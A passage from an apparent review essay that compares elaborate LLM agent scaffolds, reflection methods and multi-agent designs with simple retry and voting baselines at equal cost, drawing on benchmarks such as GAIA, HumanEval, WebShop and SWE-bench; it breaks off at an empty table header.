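AutoGPT's users paid OpenAI for every step. Xiao assumed that each step would fill GPT-4's 8,000-token context window, with 80% of the tokens in the prompt. At $0.03 per 1,000 prompt tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens, a step would cost 6.4 × $0.03 + 1.6 × $0.06 = $0.288, and a small task of 50 steps would cost $14.40. AutoGPT also had no way to save a successful sequence of steps for later use, so someone who had paid $14.40 for a Christmas recipe would have to pay it again for a Thanksgiving one.

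That estimate is close to a worst case. The song-finding agent made 94 requests for about 45 cents, roughly half a cent each. At GPT-4's prices, half a cent buys about 160 tokens of prompt, which would hardly cover AutoGPT's standing instructions. Most of those requests probably went to GPT-3.5, a cheaper and weaker model that AutoGPT also used, so some of the bad reviews may be weak evidence of what GPT-4 could do.

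The reviews are also anecdotes, and only one includes a rough comparison with something simpler. New Atlas gave the campfire task to ChatGPT with a web-search extension, which produced a list of songs almost at once, but none of the links to the song sheets worked.

### The GAIA test

A proper measurement came in November 2023 with the benchmark *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023). It has 466 questions that are tedious but conceptually easy for people, each with one short correct answer. Level 1 questions need at most about five steps and one tool, Level 2 questions roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions any number of either. One Level 1 question asks for the enrolment in a clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on a US government website. The person who wrote it took eight minutes to find the answer, which is 90.

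Mialon and colleagues tested GPT-4 without tools, GPT-4 inside AutoGPT, and GPT-4 in ChatGPT with plugins (add-ons for tasks such as browsing and calculation). The overall scores below weight the score on each level by its number of questions. For AutoGPT, that is (14.4 × 146 + 0.4 × 245 + 0 × 75)/466, or 4.7%.

| Method | Level 1, % (146 questions) | Level 2, % (245) | Level 3, % (75) | Overall, % | Minutes per Level 1 question |
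|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.0 | 5.5 | 0 | 7.0 | 0.24 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 14.6 | 0.65 |
| Person using a search engine, first page of results only | 7.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| Human annotators | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 91.7 | 6.8 |

AutoGPT answered about 22 questions correctly and plain GPT-4 averaged about 20, a difference well within chance. AutoGPT also took 40 times as long on Level 1 questions. Plain GPT-4 could not look anything up, so on questions that required the web it mostly relied on memorised facts. It still answered about six Level 2 questions correctly, while AutoGPT, which had a browser, answered one.

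Mialon and colleagues' table shows AutoGPT scoring five points higher than GPT-4 without plugins on Level 1, yet they call its results disappointing by comparison even at that level. With 146 questions, the lead could be due to chance. They ran models three times wherever they had direct access and reported the spread between runs. They report no spread for AutoGPT, so its scores probably come from a single run.

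They also suspected that AutoGPT's prompt or its GPT-4 settings might have held it back, and said that it would need a new evaluation. Bias against the program is an unlikely explanation, because the paper lists AutoGPT among its authors' affiliations.

The plugin result is harder to interpret. At the time, ChatGPT users had to choose between a mode for running code and a set of up to three plugins, and the researchers chose whichever seemed best for each question. They call the score an "oracle" estimate of how GPT-4 might do if it could pick tools well by itself. The available plugins also kept changing, so nobody can reproduce the score exactly.

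GAIA is suggestive but weak evidence for the claim about equal cost, because it covers one elaborate scaffold, reports time instead of money, and gives the simpler set-up human help. It does not show whether leaderboard gains carry over, because AutoGPT had no such gain.

### Bad design or a weak model

AutoGPT may have been a poor scaffold, in which case GPT-4 could have done better in a different one. Or GPT-4 may have been too weak to be a useful agent in any scaffold. Xiao blamed both, arguing that AutoGPT offered too few commands and that GPT-4 was not good enough at breaking problems into parts.

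The plugin score is the best evidence in GAIA that AutoGPT was badly designed. The same model answered three times as many questions with plugins, a simpler set-up, as it did with AutoGPT. A human chose the plugins, but that is much less help than answering the questions. METR later found that AutoGPT also did worse than a basic loop on the same model, in a comparison where no human picked the tools.

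GPT-4's scores suggest that the model was weak. No version of it answered a single Level 3 question, and even with plugins its score fell by two-thirds between Level 1 and Level 2. Small error rates add up over long tasks. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it finishes 59% of five-step tasks, 35% of ten-step tasks and about 0.5% of fifty-step tasks. A scaffold can improve these odds by catching errors, but AutoGPT relied on the model to catch its own. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said AutoGPT went off course partly because of the model's small context window. The reviewer for Tom's Hardware predicted that "if the language models get better, the autonomous agents will get better too."

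If AutoGPT's design was at fault, then GPT-4 had ability that a better scaffold could bring out after release, as the worried position predicts. If GPT-4 itself was at fault, there was little ability to bring out, which supports the sceptical case. The GAIA figures suggest that both were partly at fault. A better set-up raised GPT-4's score from about 5% to 15%, a large relative gain, but people scored 92%.

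### After 2023

Significant Gravitas raised $12 million in October 2023 and later turned AutoGPT into a platform on which users build and run agents that automate workflows. AutoGPT is still popular. In April 2026, Star History, a site that tracks GitHub projects, ranked it 40th in the world. BabyAGI remained a teaching example. IBM's *What is BabyAGI?* describes it as more of an "educational sandbox" than a tool for real work.

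Giving a model a goal, a browser and a loop eventually worked, after developers began to train models for it. In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. *Introducing deep research* reports that OpenAI trained it with end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. According to its system card, the model learned through this training to search, click, scroll, interpret files and run Python code. Another model graded its responses against known answers or scoring guides. AutoGPT had only described its commands to GPT-4 in a prompt and relied on the model to use them sensibly.

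OpenAI's deep research consisted of its o3 model with web browsing and Python. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, called it an "extremely simple agent", as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's Deep Research aims to compress hours of online research into minutes*. Without an elaborate scaffold, it averaged 67.4% on GAIA, with scores of 74.3%, 69.1% and 47.6% on the three levels, according to OpenAI.

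Training also seems to have improved the skill that Xiao found lacking in GPT-4. In a December 2025 review quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy wrote that models trained on automatically checkable tasks, such as maths and code puzzles, learned to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between strategies. A scaffold that prompts for a plan and a criticism at every step is less useful for a model that does this by itself.

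This history fits the claim that progress comes from the models, but it isn't a controlled test, because the model, its training and its tools all changed between AutoGPT and deep research. The best earlier entry in OpenAI's comparison had already averaged 63.6%, so most of the improvement was possible without deep research's particular methods. The questions may also have become easier for newer systems, because Mialon and colleagues published the answers to 166 of them, and those answers could have ended up in later models' training data or on pages that an agent can find.

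Scores have continued to rise, and the best agents in Starace's 2026 experiments got about 85% of the easier GAIA questions right.

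## Whether complex agents beat repeated attempts at equal cost

The GAIA test of AutoGPT could not show whether an elaborate scaffold is worth its cost. Later experiments compare elaborate scaffolds directly with repeated attempts. Repeated attempts do well when a cheap, reliable check can identify a correct answer. The best result for an elaborate scaffold comes from tasks that take hours or days, where an unfinished attempt contains work worth keeping.

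### The arithmetic of retrying

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, and a perfect verifier recognises a correct answer, the model succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 30%, the success rate is 51% with two attempts and 83% with five. So if a planning agent makes five times as many model calls as a simple loop and raises the score from 30% to 80%, that is not yet evidence that planning helps, because running the simple loop five times could do as well.

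Most verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer but also a share f of wrong ones, and the model keeps trying until an answer passes. Each attempt is correct and accepted with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise, the model tries again with the same odds. The final answer is therefore correct with probability p/(p + (1 − p)f). If p is 30% and f is 10%, that is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.07), or 81%. More attempts can't raise accuracy above 81%, because the other 19% of runs end with a wrong answer that passed the check. Halving f to 5% raises the limit to 90%.

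Both formulas apply to a single task. An average score of 50% could mean that the model has an even chance on every task, in which case a second attempt with a perfect verifier would raise the score to 75%. It could also mean that the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case retrying gains nothing. Real benchmarks fall in between, so putting an average score into the first formula overstates the benefit of retrying.

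### The HumanEval comparison

Kapoor and colleagues compared elaborate agents with retry baselines on HumanEval's 164 programming problems. They used a version in which each problem includes example tests that an agent can run on its own code, while separate tests determine whether the final program is correct.

They re-ran three agents whose code was public. Reflexion writes a reflection on each failure before trying again, and LATS searches a tree of candidate programs. LDB debugs a failing program by checking its execution step by step. The model that debugs the code can be the one that wrote it or a different one.

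The three simple baselines all stop at the first program that passes the example tests:

- Retry sends the same model the same prompt up to five times, with the temperature at zero. The answers can still differ at that setting.
- Warming also allows five attempts but raises the temperature, which makes the answers more varied. The first attempt uses 0, the second and third 0.3, and the last two 0.5.
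- Escalation starts with the small, cheap Llama-3 8B. If the program fails, it moves to GPT-3.5, then to Llama-3 70B, and finally to GPT-4.

None of them uses planning, reflection or feedback on why the model's last program failed. Kapoor and colleagues ran every system five times. The costs below cover all 164 problems at April 2024 prices.

| System | Mean accuracy, % (range over five runs) | Total cost, $ |
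|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9 (72.0–76.2) | 0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0 (84.1–85.4) | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6 (87.8–90.9) | 1.93 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0 (89.0–92.1) | 2.19 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2 (92.1–93.9) | 2.45 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0 (91.4–92.7) | 2.51 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8 (86.0–90.9) | 3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3 (92.1–94.5) | 6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-3.5 | 80.4 (78.7–83.5) | 9.49 |
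| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0 (82.3–91.5) | 134.50 |

Warming and the best LDB agent both score 93%, but the LDB agent costs 2.6 times as much. Reflexion and LATS score slightly lower on average than GPT-4 alone, though the ranges overlap. LATS also costs 55 times as much as warming. Two versions of LDB cost less than warming, but neither has an advantage over the simple baselines. When GPT-3.5 both writes and debugs, LDB costs $0.63 and scores 80.2%, while escalation scores 85.0% for less than half the cost. When GPT-4 writes and GPT-3.5 debugs, LDB costs $2.19. Sending 88% of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation would cost the same and solve about 92%.

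Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its new agent with any of these three baselines on HumanEval. They also found two errors that make elaborate agents look better than they are: many published agent scores were higher than the best of the team's own five runs, and some published baseline scores were lower than the worst.

The LATS results also weaken Davidson and colleagues' estimate of the gain from LATS, which relied on GPT-3.5 with LATS scoring higher than GPT-4. In these results, GPT-3.5 with LATS scores nine points lower than GPT-4 alone and costs five times as much, although the GPT-4 version is newer than the one in the original comparison.

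Newer models are more likely to have seen HumanEval's problems in training, so Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found a similar pattern. LATS with GPT-4 scored 83.5% and cost $360. With GPT-3.5, LATS had not finished one problem after five hours, so the researchers marked that problem as failed. The published evaluation of LATS had left it out.

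### Why the retries gained so little

The retry formula predicts a much larger gain than warming achieved. GPT-4 alone failed on 10.4% of the problems, or about 17, and warming failed on 6.8%, or about 11. If attempts were independent and the tests perfect, a second attempt would have cut GPT-4's failure rate to 0.104², or 1.1%, which is fewer than two problems, and five attempts would have left almost none.

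Faulty example tests explain some of the shortfall, but probably not most of it. To explain all of it, about 63% of wrong programs would have had to pass the tests, according to the second formula. Warming would then have rarely made a second call and would have cost about 4% more than GPT-4 alone, but it cost 27% more. GPT-4 must have repeatedly failed the example tests on the same few problems.

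On HumanEval, the best LDB agent solved no more of these problems than warming did, although an elaborate agent could in principle help where another identical attempt does not.

### How far the result reaches

GPT-4 already scored near 90% on HumanEval, so scaffolds had little room to show an advantage. A scaffold that solved a third of the remaining problems would gain only about 3.5 points, or six problems. The retry baselines could also check their answers against the example tests, and many real tasks have no such ready-made check. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear whether planning, reflection and debugging help with writing code, and that these techniques might help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. Their result is strong evidence that the published gains on HumanEval did not come from the scaffolds' design, but it provides little evidence about tasks that take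 hours.

Retries have done well on some other short tasks. *GRACE* (2026) tests agents that answer questions about data tables, and varies the number of parallel agents separately from the number of retries. A single agent with a moderate number of retries came close to the best accuracy on both benchmarks, using about 1.1 times as many tokens as a single attempt. On one benchmark, two agents with the same number of retries did best, using about twice as many tokens as a single attempt. Extra agents helped most when the agents could not retry.

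Retrying works badly when correct answers are very rare. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, 20 independent attempts succeed only 18% of the time, and an agent that can repair a nearly correct answer has an advantage. *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about a task in which a language model rewrites the formal description of a problem for a solver program. Keeping the best of five independent candidates, instead of generating only one, raised the number of improved test cases from 64 to 101 out of 150. The paper still argues that an agent's repairs should be worthwhile on more complex problems, where even 20 candidates might include no valid one.

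### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, who had also worked on the HumanEval comparison, later found in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) that retrying has limits too. They drew at least 50 programs per task from models of varying strength, kept those that passed the standard tests of HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on them. In one problem, for example, the program has to return the positive numbers in a list. One solution wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the standard tests, which contained only whole numbers.

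Weaker models produced more of these false passes. In many cases a weak model could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of its passing programs were wrong. The second formula predicts such a ceiling, since a lower p lowers it for the same f.

Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that test, even if attempts were free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. For some other models and lower penalties, it was much higher than five.

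The best number of attempts is low because tasks differ so much in difficulty. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of solving an easy task on each attempt and a 2% chance of solving a hard one, with tests that pass 10% of wrong programs. It solves nearly all the easy tasks within two attempts, so later attempts go almost entirely to hard ones. A program that passes the tests on a hard task has a 0.02/(0.02 + 0.098), or 17%, chance of being correct.

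Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their earlier case for retrying to raise accuracy. It does not restore the case for LATS or Reflexion, because they also depend on imperfect tests to decide when to stop. But an elaborate scaffold can raise the ceiling, which retries can't, by making each attempt more likely to succeed or by checking answers more strictly. If better planning raised p from 30% to 50%, with f still at 10%, the ceiling would rise from 81% to 91%.

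Designers choose how to use a verifier as well as which one to use. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that accuracy on each question depends on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers it accepts against the share of wrong ones as its acceptance threshold changes. For the same compute, sampling until an answer passes does better than best-of-N, which draws a fixed number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

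Some tasks have nearly perfect verifiers. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and an attacker can often tell whether a break-in worked. On these tasks, the ceiling on accuracy from retrying is close to 100%. The main limits are cost, tasks the model never solves, and, for attacks, the risk that a failed attempt alerts the defender.

### When the model checks its own work

Many tasks have no outside check, so some scaffolds have the model judge or revise its own answers. The equivalent simple baseline is a majority vote over repeated samples. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared self-review with majority voting using the same number of tokens, on three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The test questions were 150 from GSM8K (school-level word problems) and 150 from MATH-500 (competition problems).

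Mirzaei counted every token a method generated, including critiques and reflections. He also drew 16 answers per question and used subsets of them to work out how accurate voting would be with a given number of tokens. On MATH-500, for example, the largest model used Self-Refine, writing an answer and then criticising and rewriting it three times. This took 2,627 tokens per question and scored 66.7%, while voting with the same number of tokens scored 73.0%.

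No method did significantly better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did significantly worse. All ten involved a model inspecting its own output. Only two of the ten results remain significant after correcting for all 36 comparisons, but the method did worse than voting in all 18 comparisons that involved self-inspection. A debate between three copies of the model did not beat voting either.

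Mirzaei tested judging separately by having models pick the best of eight of their own answers, then comparing that pick with the most common answer among the eight. The 3-billion-parameter model's picks were correct on 52.0% of MATH-500 questions, while the most common answer was correct on 69.3%. For the 7-billion-parameter model the gap was only 1.3 points, well within chance variation, so larger models may be competent judges. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) used a design that is still simple, sampling many answers and having the model check each one. It raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's reasoning scores above those of OpenAI's o1-preview.

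Using a verifier to judge partial answers during a search has a similar weakness. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* finds that this kind of search beats repeated sampling when samples are few. As the number of samples grows, the verifier's ranking mistakes reduce the advantage, and eventually the search does worse than repeated sampling.

Small models answering maths questions without tools are very different from agents. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, tested a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a ReAct loop. He ran 500 questions from HotPotQA, 500 from FEVER and 1,015 from GSM8K, three times each. He compared a single run, Reflexion, a vote over three runs, a version in which the model combines three runs into one answer, and a revision step in which the model rereads a finished run and may rewrite the answer.

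| Method | HotPotQA, % | Tokens per question | FEVER, % | Tokens per question | GSM8K, % | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ReAct run | 38.3 | 9,162 | 62.2 | 3,508 | 75.7 | 3,720 |
| Revision of one run | 39.2 | 12,399 | 63.7 | 5,996 | 85.9 | 4,752 |
| Vote over three runs | 44.4 | 27,846 | 63.3 | 10,752 | 79.2 | 11,434 |
| Model combines three runs | 42.8 | 35,398 | 66.7 | 15,037 | 87.7 | 13,945 |
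| Reflexion, up to seven runs | 46.0 | 46,567 | 78.4 | 18,715 | 84.7 | 5,676 |

Reflexion has the highest scores on the two benchmarks that rely on tools. But for Reflexion alone, Simhadri's program compared the answer with the correct one after each attempt and stopped if they matched. Nobody can do this in real use, and Simhadri warns that the accuracy and cost figures are both optimistic.

The problem is worst on FEVER, where each claim has one of only three labels. An agent that guessed each label in turn, without reading anything, would score 100% under this stopping rule, so Reflexion's 16-point gain on FEVER is very weak evidence for reflection. On HotPotQA, Reflexion leads voting by less than two points, which is within the variation between runs, and uses two-thirds more tokens. A fair test would give a retry baseline the same access to the correct answers.

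The revision step is better evidence for elaborate methods because it works without access to the correct answers. On GSM8K it beats the vote by almost seven points at less than half the cost. However, a much smaller Qwen model in Mirzaei's paper scored 88.7% on a sample of GSM8K with one plain chain of reasoning, compared with 75.7% for Gemini in the ReAct loop. The loop, or the way it extracted answers, probably made Gemini worse at arithmetic, and revision may mostly have corrected the resulting errors. On the other two benchmarks, revision gained only about one point.

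### Learning from a failed attempt

Reflexion's premise is that an agent with notes on its last failure has a better chance than one that starts fresh. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MiniWoB, a set of small computer tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In both benchmarks, the environment reports success. Every method had up to six attempts and continued from the same first attempt, so a lucky start could not favour one of them. The retry baseline carried no notes forward.

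Bai and colleagues tested their new method, VEX², alongside three existing ones, including Reflexion. After each failure, VEX² prompts the model to list possible strategies and divide the remaining attempts among them, for example three attempts on a different product and two on rechecking the current one. The table shows the share of tasks solved within six attempts.

| Benchmark and model | Retry, % | Reflexion, % | VEX², % |
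|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 93.9 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 | 61.0 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 | 56.0 |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 | 58.0 |

Reflexion beat retry with two of the models and lost to it with the third. The other two existing methods, which keep a cheat sheet or a growing list of lessons, also helped in some settings and hurt in others. Notes can hurt by committing the agent to a wrong explanation. In one WebShop task, the agent with reflections failed all six attempts, while the agent without them happened to try a different product and succeeded on its second attempt.

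VEX² scored higher than retry in all six settings, although chance could explain both of its leads with GLM-4.7-FlashX. On 100 WebShop tasks with GPT-5.4 nano, it solved every task that retry solved and 17 that retry missed. This is good evidence that an elaborate method can solve more tasks in the same number of attempts. The evidence about equal cost is weaker because Bai and colleagues matched the number of attempts instead of tokens, and VEX² uses extra tokens after each failure to make another model call and add the result to the next prompt.

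They also tested reflection on ALFWorld, where Shinn and colleagues had reported a large advantage for it. With GPT-4o mini and six attempts, an agent that always saw its reflections solved 76.1% of the tasks, and one that never saw them solved 74.6%. Each solved some tasks that the other missed, 15 for the agent with reflections and 13 for the one without. Hiding the reflections a quarter of the time raised the success rate to 81.3%, which suggests that mixing advice with fresh starts works better than either alone.

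An agent can also pass its actual work to a later attempt, instead of notes about it. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, saved snapshots of the whole machine during a coding run, including files, installed software and databases. When a run failed, a new agent continued from a promising snapshot. They compared this method with fresh retries on five tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Each method had one million tokens per trial and five trials per task.

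Retrying solved 17 of the 25 trials and the snapshot method solved 6. Graviet works for Daytona, the company whose snapshots the experiment used, so bias in favor of snapshots is unlikely to explain the loss. The snapshot method split its budget between the original run and its successors, which often ran out of tokens. Successors also had to work out what the previous agent had been doing. One used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000 over 11. Snapshots also preserved mistakes, and the program chose among them using crude signs of progress such as file edits.

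Starting from a snapshot did work better on a task that Graviet and Shah built for the purpose, in which progress was stored in a database. Agents that started from a snapshot succeeded in four of five trials, while agents that started fresh or with only the saved code changes never succeeded. However, the researchers chose the point where the snapshot was taken, so the test did not cover the problem of finding a good one.

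### Long searches with a running score

Some tasks have no single correct answer, but every attempt receives a score, so an agent can keep improving its best result. Many elaborate systems for such tasks use code evolution, in which a language model repeatedly modifies and combines earlier programs, selected by rules that favour good or varied ones. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared such systems with two simpler methods. In independent sampling, the model writes many programs separately and the best is kept. Sequential sampling also shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of score.

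Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolution system, on six of nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling did so on four. These counts are rough, because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's closed system, did far better on one problem, finding how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. It found 593, compared with 438 for both simple methods and 402 for ShinkaEvolve, but its budget is unknown and probably much larger.

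How the problem was stated mattered more than the search method. AlphaEvolve had improved the known bound on one inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521, where lower is better. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three methods they ran then reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. That improvement, which came from human expertise, is almost 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

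They also tested systems that search for new agent scaffolds, using questions from the AIME mathematics contest. None of the scaffolds these systems found did better on the following year's questions than a plain vote over ten answers.

In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling matched or beat the specialised agent AIDE in six, while independent sampling did so in three. Building on earlier attempts helped there, even without an elaborate system. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, where they asked Claude Opus 5 to build prediction models for nine scientific tasks. On a scale where 1 matches the published deep-learning method, the best of five attempts averaged 0.90, ten rounds of revision 0.92 and five hours of revision 0.96. These differences are not statistically significant,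 the costs were not equal, and the agents that revised their work could read documentation that often gave the published score.

Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) report the clearest improvement from an added design at equal cost, in *Fork-and-Flush*. They noticed that when the same agent worked on the same research task several times, each run settled on one family of ideas and kept refining it, even if another run had found a much better one. Their method starts four agents from scratch and continues only the one with the best score. After a third of the budget, and again after two-thirds, it copies the current agent's files to four new agents with empty conversation histories. Each new agent gets about 6% of the budget, and only the best one continues.

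Cai and colleagues compared fork-and-flush with one long run and with best-of-four, which divides the same budget among four independent runs. The 13 tasks included scheduling, code-breaking and designing a very small image classifier. Most of the agents used GPT-5.6, and each run cost between about $60 and $1,000. With each task scored from 0 to 1, fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, best-of-four 0.54 and the single run 0.47. Fork-and-flush had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks, with five runs of each method in nearly every case.

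The scale exaggerates some small differences. On one task, fork-and-flush averaged 72.81 points and best-of-four averaged 72.74. On others the gap was large, such as 57.5 to 20.7 on a programming contest task. Both parts of the method contributed. On 11 of the tasks, clearing the history alone raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, making copies alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71.

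Fork-and-flush resembles the snapshot method that lost badly on Terminal-Bench, since both give saved work to agents with no memory of how it was produced. The results probably differ because of the tasks and the budgets. Cai and colleagues could use an exact score to choose the best branch, while Graviet and Shah had to guess from file edits and test activity. Cai and colleagues' budgets also allowed a new agent to spend hours understanding the files it inherited.

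Fork-and-flush is also not very elaborate. It restarts an ordinary coding agent on a fixed schedule, and it uses parallel attempts itself. But it gets considerably better results than independent attempts with the same model and budget. A safety evaluator who keeps the best of several independent runs could therefore underestimate what the model can do on a task that lasts for days and gives scores along the way.

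## Whether several agents beat one

Agents in a multi-agent system exchange messages, unlike the parallel agents in fork-and-flush, so a fair test has to separate the effect of the messages from that of the extra model calls. When researchers have held budgets roughly equal, messages have usually helped little, and on some tasks they have made results much worse. The clearest gains come on tasks with parts that agents can work on separately.

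### How the main designs work

In a debate, several copies of a model answer the same question separately. Each copy then reads the other answers and may revise its own. After one or more rounds, a vote or a final model call decides the answer. Debate could help if a copy detects a mistake in another copy's answer that it would miss in its own.

An orchestrator is a lead agent that splits a task, gives each part to a worker with a fresh context, and combines the results. The workers can search in parallel and save space in the lead agent's context.

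A role-based pipeline gives each instance a job, such as planner, programmer or tester, and passes the work from one to the next. A tester that has not seen the programmer's reasoning may be less likely to repeat its errors.

All three designs depend on what the messages contain. According to LangChain, the AI company Cognition argued in 2025 that it is hard to give each subagent the context it needs. Messages can also make results worse even when they arrive intact. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting question on which criticism from other agents led the group to drop a correct minority view. On another question, the early stages of a pipeline supplied weak evidence, and the later stages turned it into a confident probability without checking it.

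*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identified 14 kinds of failure in more than 200 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), 42% of failures came from how the system was specified, 37% from agents working at cross purposes, and 21% from poor checking of the result. Vague instructions and poor checking can also ruin a single agent's work, so only the 37% is clearly due to using several agents.

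Some early multi-agent failures were formatting errors rather than wrong answers. *MASLab* (2025) examined an unusually weak result from AgentVerse, a framework in which the model must first list, in a fixed format, the agents it will use. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, formatting errors accounted for 57% of the failures on competition maths.

### Google's comparison across six kinds of task

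*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest controlled comparison. The researchers, mostly at Google, tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude Sonnet families on six benchmarks, with the same tools and prompts throughout. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: an orchestrator with workers, peers that debated, a hybrid of those two, and independent agents whose outputs a program simply joined. The study covered 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The table shows average scores for three of the designs.

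| Task | One agent, % | Orchestrator and workers, % | Independent agents, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9 | 63.1 | about 55 |
| Office work (WorkBench) | 62.9 | 62.1 | about 56 |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8 | 31.9 | about 21 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2 | 50.6 | 44.4 |
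| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Agents debating as peers did best on office work, at 66.4%, and on web research, at 34.7%. Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change relative to one agent was −0.3%.

The runs suggest why the results differ so much. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent went through the sources in turn and covered fewer. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the item. In the multi-agent run, the orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup and an inventory check to two agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

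Kim and colleagues say that they matched reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But their figures for successes per token imply that the orchestrator teams used about three times as many tokens per trial as the single agent, and the hybrid teams about five times as many. If so, the teams did worse than the single agent on PlanCraft despite using more tokens, and the extra tokens may explain some of the teams' gain in financial analysis.

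None of the designs is a retry baseline or a plain vote. The independent agents did badly partly because nothing chose between their outputs, so their scores are weak evidence about repeated attempts. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each, so each model's score with each design has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

The paper reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by errors, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. The task failure rate rose much less, from 53% for one agent to 63% for independent agents.

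### Debate against voting

A debate among five copies of a model produces at least five answers, and a vote over five answers often beats a single answer even if the copies never discuss them. *Debate or Vote* (2025) therefore measured the effects of voting and discussion separately. Voting alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on seven benchmarks from 72% to 77%, and a second model's from 62% to 72%. The paper concludes that voting accounts for most of the gains usually credited to debate.

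More discussion can make the result worse. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) varied the number of agents and debate rounds on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The researchers chose StrategyQA because debate had already beaten single agents on it. Adding agents raised accuracy, as adding samples to a vote would, but adding rounds of debate before the vote lowered it.

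Debate might still help on particular questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gave debate and voting the same compute limit and found debate only slightly ahead on average, because it corrected some wrong answers but also changed some right answers to wrong ones. A system that could predict which questions would benefit could use debate only on those. In the paper, three initial votes could identify questions on which debate was safe, but not those on which it was useful.

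Most of these tests used small open models, as did Mirzaei's token-matched test, in which debate also failed to beat voting. The tests are good evidence that the original debate results lacked a proper baseline, but weaker evidence about what today's best models could gain from reading each other's work.

### One agent and several with equal thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, fixed the number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. A single agent got all the tokens for one call, while a team divided the same number among its members. The table shows average accuracy across the four models and both question sets.

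| Thinking tokens | One agent, % | Pipeline, % | Workers on subtasks, % | Workers with roles, % | Debate, % | Judge picks an answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
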